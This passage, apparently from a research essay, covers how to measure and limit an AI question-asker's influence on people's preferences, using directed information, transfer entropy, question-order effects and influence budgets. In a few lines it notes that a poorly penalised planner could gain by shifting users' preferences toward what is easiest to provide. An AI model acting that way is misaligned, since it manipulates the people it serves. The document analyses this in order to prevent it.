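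Armstrong and colleagues propose a remedy that can make any learning process uninfluenceable. In their example, a system is told to pursue whatever aim someone writes in an envelope an hour from now. The system could write the aim itself. If it must instead pursue the aim that someone would have written had the system never been switched on, it gains nothing by writing in the envelope. Similarly, an asker would learn what a person would have wanted if it had never asked her anything. It would then have nothing to gain from changing her mind, but it would also ignore any change of mind its questions caused, including one she is glad of.

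### Splitting a dialogue by direction

The other approach looks only at what the two speakers say, not at the asker's beliefs. Mutual information measures how closely the questions and answers depend on each other, but it is symmetric, so it can't show who is affecting whom. Directed information splits mutual information into two parts, one for each direction.

According to Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Information*, the idea goes back to the 1960s, when Hans Marko described dialogue as an exchange between two random processes and used his theory to analyse how two monkeys behaved towards each other. James Massey gave the measure its present form in 1990. Write $q^t$ for all the questions up to turn $t$, and $y^{t-1}$ for all the answers before it. The directed information from questions to answers is

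$$I(q^n \to y^n) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} I(q^t;\, y_t \mid y^{t-1})$$

Each term says how much the questions so far help to predict the next answer, for someone who already knows the earlier answers. Massey showed that the total dependence is the sum of this flow and a flow in the other direction:

$$I(q^n; y^n) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} I(q^t;\, y_t \mid y^{t-1}) + \sum_{t=1}^{n} I(y^{t-1};\, q_t \mid q^{t-1})$$

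The second sum measures how much the earlier answers help predict the next question. It is large when the asker follows up on what people tell it.

Transfer entropy is a similar measure with a limited memory. It asks how much one speaker's recent turns help to predict the other's next turn, given the other's own recent turns:

$$T_{q \to y} = I(q_{t-k+1}, \ldots, q_t;\; y_t \mid y_{t-l}, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

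Here $k$ and $l$ are the numbers of recent questions and answers that count.

In an ordinary interview, most of the information flowing from questions to answers does not reflect influence on the answerer. Suppose an asker picks at random between "Do you own a dog?" and "Which city do you live in?" The answer reveals which question was asked, so the directed information is 1 bit, although neither question changes what anyone wants. Another asker picks at random between the neutral and the leading question about messaging apps. The leading question changes the preferences of 15% of the people who hear it, but the directed information is only 0.013 bits, because people answer "privacy" or "convenience" either way. If this asker always asked the leading question, the directed information would be zero, because the question would never vary.

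### Three hundred attempts at persuasion

*Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (Goodall, Luppi and Mediano, 2026) adapts transfer entropy to written conversation. A small language model estimates the probability of someone's next message twice, once with the other person's recent messages and once without them. The difference, averaged over the message's tokens (words or pieces of words), is the transfer from the other person.

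In 300 conversations where one person tried to persuade another to give money to charity, the transfer from persuader to persuadee averaged 1.70 bits per token, compared with 0.05 in the other direction. The persuader had the larger effect in 98% of conversations. The pattern was the same with two other language models.

These figures may mainly reflect who chooses the topic rather than who persuades whom. The persuader introduces the charity, explains it and asks questions, while the persuadee replies. The persuader's messages make a reply such as "No, I don't want to give to that charity" much easier to predict, even though the person who writes it has not been persuaded.

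The results for particular strategies support this reading. Transfer was lower in conversations where the persuader told a personal story (by 0.51 standard deviations), cited the charity's credentials (0.45), asked for a small favour before a larger one (0.40) or explained how the donation worked (0.39). The paper's supplement shows smaller differences for logical arguments (0.30) and for asking whether the persuadee knew the charity (0.26). Questions about the persuadee's opinions or personal background made no clear difference.

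Goodall and colleagues suggest that a personal story or a list of credentials is self-contained, so it does little to predict what the other person will say next. They stress that such a strategy may still persuade. The persuaders chose their own strategies, so the differences may come from the kinds of conversation in which people tell stories. In a statistical model that included all ten strategies, only personal stories and logical arguments were still clearly associated with lower transfer.

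The donations are a better test, because giving money is closer to a preference than choosing words. Transfer from the persuader did not predict whether the persuadee donated (p = 0.84). The number of times the persuader explained how the donation worked did predict it (p = 0.013), although that strategy was associated with lower transfer. Only 80 conversations ended without a donation, so the study could have missed a modest link between transfer and donating. Still, transfer would have been a poor way to find the most persuasive messages in this study.

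The study's results on therapy are more encouraging. Goodall and colleagues compared 133 sessions of motivational interviewing, a style of counselling in which the therapist tries to draw out the client's own reasons to change. Transfer from therapist to client averaged 1.62 bits per token in sessions that experts rated low quality and 0.76 in those rated high quality. A therapist who confronts and advises may leave the client little to do but respond. High transfer might therefore help identify an asker that dominates a conversation. However, only 23 sessions were rated low quality, and an asker can dominate a conversation without changing what the other person wants.

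### Predicting words and changing preferences

Transfer entropy can mislead even as a measure of effects on words. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) explains that it measures correlation after allowing for the past, not direct effect. If a data leak is in the news, an interviewer and her interviewee may both bring up privacy, and her words will help predict his even if they don't affect him. Goodall and colleagues accept this limit and say that a causal reading requires that no hidden factor drives both speakers, that the statistics of the conversation stay stable, and that the language model predicts well.

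An automated asker can remove the hidden factors by choosing each question using only the recorded dialogue and a random number. Nothing outside the record can then affect both the question and the answer, so a designer who accounts for the whole record can treat the flow of information from questions to answers as causal. This effect alone doesn't show that the questions changed the person's preferences, because questions are supposed to affect answers.

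*Information Flows?* (James, Barnett and Crutchfield, 2015) shows that transfer entropy can also miss an effect completely. In one example, two random sequences of zeros and ones determine a third, which is 1 only when the other two differ. Neither sequence alone helps to predict the third, so the transfer entropy from each is zero. Transfer entropy could likewise miss the effect of a question that pushes some people towards privacy and equally many towards convenience, if the record does not distinguish the two groups. James and colleagues say that directed information has the same flaws.

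Some researchers define influence as predictability. In *Identifying Influential Actions in Human-Robot Interactions*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) call a robot's action influential if knowing about it reduces uncertainty about what happens next. In their test with six people, the method picked out moments when the robot finished moving closer or began to back away, after which people adjusted their distance. This definition makes sense for movement, but it doesn't address whether a preference has changed, since someone who steps back from a robot may want the same amount of space as before.

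Transfer entropy can also be part of the score that a system tries to maximise. *Influence-Based Reward Modulation for Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Interaction* (Jiang, Croft and Burke, 2026) adds it to a robot's reward, multiplied by a scaling factor that can make the robot seek or resist influence. The paper measures transfer entropy from the person's past actions to the robot's next action, so seeking influence makes the robot more responsive to the person.

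Subtracting the opposite flow, from questions to answers, is an unreliable way to penalise influence. In the invented comparison, it would penalise the questions about dogs and cities about 75 times as heavily as the mixture of neutral and leading questions. It would also discourage changes of subject, which the asker often needs to make to learn anything new.

A better measure would use people's later choices instead of their next answers. The designer would then have to vary the questions, preferably at random, as in the experiments described earlier.

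## Scoring single questions or whole dialogues

An influence penalty treats each question as if it had an influence of its own. But a person hears each question after some questions and before others, so perhaps nobody can sensibly weigh information against influence one question at a time. No published work seems to make this objection in full, but it could run as follows:

1. To score a question, the asker needs an amount of information and an amount of influence that belong to that question.
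2. Once preferences can move, information has no fixed target, so the amounts from separate questions do not add up to anything useful.
3. Influence does not add up either, because changes can cancel out and questions that are harmless alone can combine.
4. What matters to the person is how the whole dialogue leaves her.
5. The trade-off therefore exists only for whole dialogues.

Much of this is true, but the conclusion does not follow.

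### Information needs a fixed target

Information about the preference a person had at the start, $\theta_0$, does add up. By the chain rule for mutual information,

$$I(\theta_0;\, y_1, \ldots, y_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} I(\theta_0;\, y_t \mid h_{t-1})$$

where $h_{t-1}$ is the dialogue before turn $t$. *Policy-Based Bayesian Experimental Design for Non-Differentiable Implicit Models* (2022) gives the derivation for a sequence of experiments. *Bayesian Sequential Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models* (2021) proves a matching result, that adding up the gains after each answer gives the same expected total as comparing the final belief with the first one.

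Both papers assume that what is being learned stays fixed. A person's initial preferences, $\theta_0$, do stay fixed even if she changes her mind during the dialogue, so the rule still applies to them. But each question's share of the total depends on when it is asked. Suppose an asker puts both the neutral and the leading question from the messaging example to the same person, and the leading question converts 30% of convenience-first people whether it comes first or second.

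| Order | Bits from the first question | Bits from the second question | Total about the starting preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, then leading | 0.278 | 0.236 | 0.514 |
| Leading, then neutral | 0.351 | 0.028 | 0.379 |

The neutral question is worth ten times as much when it comes first. If it comes second, some people have already changed their preference, and their answers describe the new one.

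When a preference keeps changing, the information from each answer can add up to more than the preference ever holds. In an extreme case, each question resets a person's preference between two options as if by a coin toss, and she then reports it without error. Each answer gives one bit about what she wants at that moment, so ten answers give ten bits, even though her preference never holds more than one. The asker has still learned nothing about what she wanted originally. An asker that scored questions this way would get a higher total by repeatedly changing people's preferences.

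A designer could instead target the final preference, and the chain rule would still apply. But the final preference depends on later questions, so the asker could not score an early question without planning them.

### Influence can cancel or combine

Suppose one question raises the probability that a person would choose the private app from 0.5 to 0.7, and the next lowers it to 0.5 again. The sizes of the two shifts sum to 0.4, but the net change is zero. The right figure depends on what happens between the two questions. If the person installs an app after the first question, the second comes too late to affect that choice.

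Two questions can also change a person's preferences together even if neither does alone. Hearing only "Who owns your messaging app?" or only "Have you ever sent a message about your health?" may leave a person's view of privacy unchanged. If she hears both, she may picture a company reading about her health and start to care more about privacy, and testing each question alone would miss that influence.

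Survey researchers have repeatedly shown that earlier questions change later answers. *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013) gives the figures for a Gallup poll of 1,002 respondents about Bill Clinton and Al Gore.

| | Called honest when he came first | Called honest when he came second |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 50% | 57% |
| Gore | 68% | 60% |

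Gore's lead was 18 points when each man came first and 3 points when each came second. Neither question tried to persuade anyone.

An older experiment, from 1948, found a much larger effect. In it, 37% of Americans said the United States should admit Communist reporters. The figure was 73% among people who were first asked whether a country like Russia should admit American reporters. The usual explanation is that the first question makes people think about fairness, so they feel they should grant the other side the same right.

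Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018), in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, repeated two other classic order experiments with 25,640 people in 12 countries. One pair of questions asked whether businesses and labour unions should be free to spend money on elections. Order changed the answers to at least one question in all seven samples where people favoured one group over the other, and in none of the four where they did not. The effect of question order can therefore depend on the population.

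The effect can also run in only one direction. In a 2014 Gallup sample of Americans, 65% supported legal abortion for a married woman who wants no more children when that question came first. Only 55% did when it followed a question about abortion if the baby may have a serious defect. Support in the case of a defect was about the same in either order.

The influence of an earlier question may depend on how a person answered it. Smith's *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects* examined ten order effects and found that eight were wholly or partly concentrated among people who had given certain answers. For example, some people rated their confidence in major companies before saying whether they agreed with gloomy statements, such as that the rich get richer, and others rated it afterwards. Among those who agreed with that statement, 23% had a great deal of confidence when the confidence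 question came first, and 12% did when it came after the statements. Among those who disagreed, 39% had a great deal of confidence in both orders.

Opposite changes can offset each other in the average here as well. People who agreed with none of six such statements seemed to gain confidence after considering them (52% compared with 40%), though those groups were so small that this could be chance. Smith concludes that the total effect on individuals can be much larger than the net effect on the average.

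In *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014) analysed 70 national surveys, each with 651 to 3,006 participants. They predicted that if reversing the order of two questions raises the share of people who say yes to both, it lowers the share who say no to both by the same amount, so the two changes cancel (Inside Science, *Quantum Math Could Explain Irrational Reasoning*, 2014). The surveys fitted this prediction when the questions came back to back, but the pattern disappeared in a survey that put a third question between them.

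The prediction comes from a model that uses mathematics from quantum physics. The model represents a person's state as an arrow and gives each question its own pair of axes, one for yes and one for no. Answering a question turns the arrow onto one of that question's axes, and the next question starts from there. In this model, a question's effect always depends on the person's state when it is asked.

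None of these experiments proves that preferences changed. People may have understood the second question differently, or judged Clinton by comparison with Gore. In *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, Busemeyer and Wang (2017) looked for changes within individuals by asking 325 people about one issue, then a related issue, then the first again, for 12 pairs of issues. A typical person's answers to the repeated question varied by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. But no one was asked the same question twice without the related one in between, so the variation could be ordinary noise, and repeating the question invited people to reconsider.

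Order effects also don't always occur. Smith estimates that unplanned ones appear about once in every 40 to 60 survey questions. The rate is probably higher for an asker, because the estimate comes mostly from unrelated questions, while an asker's questions usually concern one decision.

### Splitting the total by turn

The objection is right that a question's wording has no fixed influence. It does not follow that a dialogue's influence cannot be divided among its questions. Suppose the asker plans $T$ questions. Let $m_t$ be the average weight that people would give privacy, at some fixed later time, if the asker put the first $t$ questions and then stopped. Then

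$$m_T - m_0 = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (m_t - m_{t-1})$$

The left side is the influence of the whole dialogue compared with never asking anything. Each term on the right compares asking one more question with stopping now. The equation is exact because every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel. The changes measured against stopping now therefore add up to the total measured against never asking, which makes the two no-question baselines consistent.

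Statisticians call these terms blip effects. *Hypothesis Testing of Blip Effects in Sequential Causal Inference* (2020) defines a blip effect as the effect of a treatment compared with no treatment, given everything that happened before, when no further treatment follows. Here, the treatment is a question.

An invented example adds a third question, "Which features do you use most?", to the ones about the app's owner and health messages. The person's weight on privacy starts at 50 and would stay there if nobody asked her anything. Asking only the owner question or only the health question doesn't change the weight, but asking both raises it by 12 points. The features question reminds her of convenience and lowers the weight by 6 points if she has already heard both of the others, or by 2 points if she has not.

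| Order | Owner question | Health question | Features question | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner, health, features | 0 | +12 | −6 | +6 |
| Health, owner, features | +12 | 0 | −6 | +6 |
| Features, owner, health | 0 | +12 | −2 | +10 |

The terms in each row add up exactly. But the 12 points go to whichever of the owner and health questions is asked later, so a question's score depends on its position in the dialogue.

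A question's effect also depends on the questions that follow it. In the first order, the owner question has a term of 0, because stopping after it would leave her at 50. Without it, the other two questions would have left her at 48 instead of 56, so by this measure its influence is 8 points. The health question also has an influence of 8, and the features question has −6. These influences sum to 10, although the dialogue moved her by only 6, because removing questions one at a time counts the combined effect of the owner and health questions twice.

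Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, draw a similar distinction for AI agents. They randomise whether an agent's proposed action is reviewed, then estimate the effect of one review both when no more follow and when later reviews remain random. They warn that separate effects do not generally add up to the effect of a whole policy, because a different policy leads to different situations. The split above avoids this problem only because every term uses the situations that the planned dialogue produces, so a designer cannot reuse a term from one dialogue in another.

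A penalty usually depends on the size of a change, not its direction. The total size can also be split exactly among the questions, by penalizing each one for how much further it moves the person's preferences from where they would have been if nobody had asked her anything. In the first order, the penalties are 0, 12 and −6. The negative penalty rewards the asker for correcting its own influence, but the total can never fall below zero, so the asker cannot gain by pushing someone away and then bringing her back.

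### When small steps limit the total

A more cautious asker would penalize every step, including corrections, by its size. The three steps above would get a total penalty of 18 points, although the net change is 6. With a suitable measure of distance, the total is never less than the net change, so keeping the total low also keeps the net change low.

The measure must satisfy the triangle inequality, which means that the direct distance between two points is never longer than the distance through a third. Total variation distance satisfies it, but Kullback–Leibler divergence does not. Suppose one question moves the share of people who put privacy first from 50% to 65%, and a second then moves it to 80%. In total variation, the steps are 0.15 each and the whole change is 0.30. In divergence, the steps are 0.066 and 0.078 bits, which sum to 0.144, while the whole change is 0.278 bits. An asker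 that limited the summed divergence would therefore allow almost twice as much influence as it appeared to.

The steps must also be taken from the dialogue as planned. When tested separately, the owner, health and features questions have influences of 0, 0 and 2 points, for a total of 2, but together they have an influence of 6 points.

### Estimating the terms

Past dialogues are a poor source for these estimates if the asker adapted to people's answers. Vansteelandt and Joffe (2014), in *Structural Nested Models and G-estimation*, illustrate the problem using the example of a drug for anaemia in kidney patients. An early dose changes a patient's blood count, which affects the next dose and is also linked to survival. An ordinary regression gives misleading results whether or not it adjusts for the blood count.

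An answer about privacy plays the same part in a dialogue. The first question affects it, the asker uses it to choose the next question, and it is linked to what the person will end up wanting. James Robins and others developed methods for this problem. Vansteelandt and Joffe review these methods, and Sawarni and colleagues use some of them.

Random assignment at every turn makes estimation easier but provides little direct evidence about stopping. If the asker asks a question with probability one half at each turn, only one dialogue in 1,024 will go ten more turns without a question, so estimates of the effect of stopping have to rely mostly on the statistical model.

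A simpler design, not taken from these papers, is to stop each dialogue after a randomly chosen number of questions and measure everyone's preference at the same later time. The difference in preference between people who stopped after four questions and people who stopped after five is then the fifth question's term. A ten-question plan needs 11 groups, including one that hears no questions. To detect an effect of 0.24 standard deviations at any turn, the experiment would need about 280 people per group, or about 3,100 in all.

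### Looking one question ahead or many

An asker with such estimates can score each candidate question by the information it gives about the starting preference, minus λ times the influence it would have if the dialogue stopped there. It asks the highest-scoring question and repeats. This approach is greedy because it ignores what comes later. According to *Optimal experimental design* (2024), a review of the field, much research on choosing experiments in sequence uses greedy methods because they are simple and work when the number of experiments is unknown. An asker also needs a method that works for dialogues of unknown length, since people may leave at any time.

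Greedy scoring can pick the wrong question even with perfect estimates. In the messaging example, a greedy asker with λ below 0.49 asks the leading question first and finishes with 0.379 bits. An asker that planned both turns would ask the neutral question first and finish with 0.514 bits. Both orders change the preferences of 15% of people, so the greedy asker gets about a quarter less information without reducing its influence.

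A simulation in *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design via approximate dynamic programming* (2016) has a similar structure. A vehicle takes two measurements of a drifting pollution cloud to find its source, with a penalty that grows with the square of the distance it moves. The greedy vehicle first goes left, where the first measurement is most informative, and then has to chase the cloud as the wind carries it right. The planning vehicle generally moves right from the start. Over 1,000 runs, planning earned an average reward of 0.15, compared with 0.07 for greedy choice. Unlike the vehicle, which doesn't move the source, an asker may change the preference it is trying to learn.

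*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) showed how a system could plan its questions. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) describes a system that acts over time without seeing the true state. In Boutilier's version, the hidden state is what the user wants. At each turn, the system either asks a question, which carries a penalty, or makes a decision for the user, which ends the dialogue.

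Boutilier values questions by how much they improve the decision. A greedy system, which picks the best next question by this measure, may never ask one, because sometimes no single answer could change the decision but two answers together could. Expected information gain avoids this problem, since an answer can provide information without changing any decision. Even so, Cohn, Singh and Durfee (2014) point out in *Characterizing EVOI-Sufficient k-Response Query Sets in Decision Problems* that picking the most valuable question at every turn does not generally produce the best sequence.

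Boutilier assumes that the user's preferences never change and that questions have no effect on them. A natural extension lets them move:

$$V(b) = \max\Big\{\max_d U(d, b),\;\; \max_q \Big[-c(q) - \lambda\,\Delta(q, b) + \sum_y p(y \mid q, b)\, V(b_{q,y})\Big]\Big\}$$

Here $b$ is the asker's belief and $V(b)$ is the best score it can expect from that point. $U(d, b)$ is the expected value of decision $d$, $c(q)$ is the burden of answering question $q$, and $\Delta(q, b)$ is the influence the question is expected to add. After asking $q$ and hearing the answer $y$, the asker updates its belief to $b_{q,y}$ by first predicting how the question changed the person's preferences and then applying Bayes' rule to $y$.

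The belief must cover both the person's current preference and the one she would have had if nobody had asked her anything. Otherwise the asker cannot tell whether a question would correct an earlier shift or cause a new one. The designer must also choose which preference $U$ should serve. If it is the current one and λ is small, the planner can gain by moving people towards whatever is easiest to provide, as with Bob and the conspiracy theories. A greedy asker is less able to do this because it does not look for sequences of questions whose gains come later.

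### An allowance for the whole dialogue

A designer who finds λ hard to choose can instead limit the influence of the whole dialogue, and that limit then determines λ. Suppose an asker has five candidate questions whose information and influence do not depend on the order in which they are asked.

| Question | Information (bits) | Influence (points) | Bits per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0 | no limit |
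| B | 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.15 | 3 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.12 | 4 | 0.03 |
| E | 0.30 | 15 | 0.02 |

With an allowance of 5 points, the best choice is A, B and C, which give 0.45 bits. Any λ between 0.03 and 0.05 bits per point produces the same choice, because only those three questions then have positive scores. Raising the allowance to 9 points adds D and lowers λ to between 0.02 and 0.03. A limit of 5 points on each question separately would already have allowed D, for a total of 9 points.

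The match is not always perfect. With an allowance of 8 points, the best choice is still A, B and C, which leaves 3 points unused. But the mismatch is smaller than when a cap applies to a single question, because the asker can spread the allowance over several questions.

Real askers do not know all their candidate questions in advance. A designer could set λ using earlier dialogues, raising it until the average influence per dialogue falls to the limit, but some people's preferences could still change a great deal. To protect each person, the asker would have to keep a running total of influence and raise λ as the total nears the limit. Once the total reached the limit, the asker could ask only questions with no expected influence, even if an important subject remained, so it would need some idea of which subjects are still to come.

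| Method | What the asker needs to know |
|---|---|
| Greedy scoring | Each question's information and influence, given the dialogue so far and assuming that it then stops |
| Planning | The same for every dialogue that might follow, including how each question would move the person |
| Dialogue-wide allowance | The same as greedy scoring, plus a running total of influence and an idea of what later questions will offer |

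Planning whole dialogues takes by far the most computation. With 20 possible questions, two possible answers to each and five turns, there are about 102 million possible dialogues. Searching this many also makes the optimizer's curse worse, because the planner will tend to find sequences whose influence its model underestimates. Looking two turns ahead involves only 1,600 sequences and would be enough to put the neutral question before the leading one. Until someone tests a preference dynamics model on real dialogues, a short look ahead combined with an allowance for the whole dialogue seems safer than a full plan.
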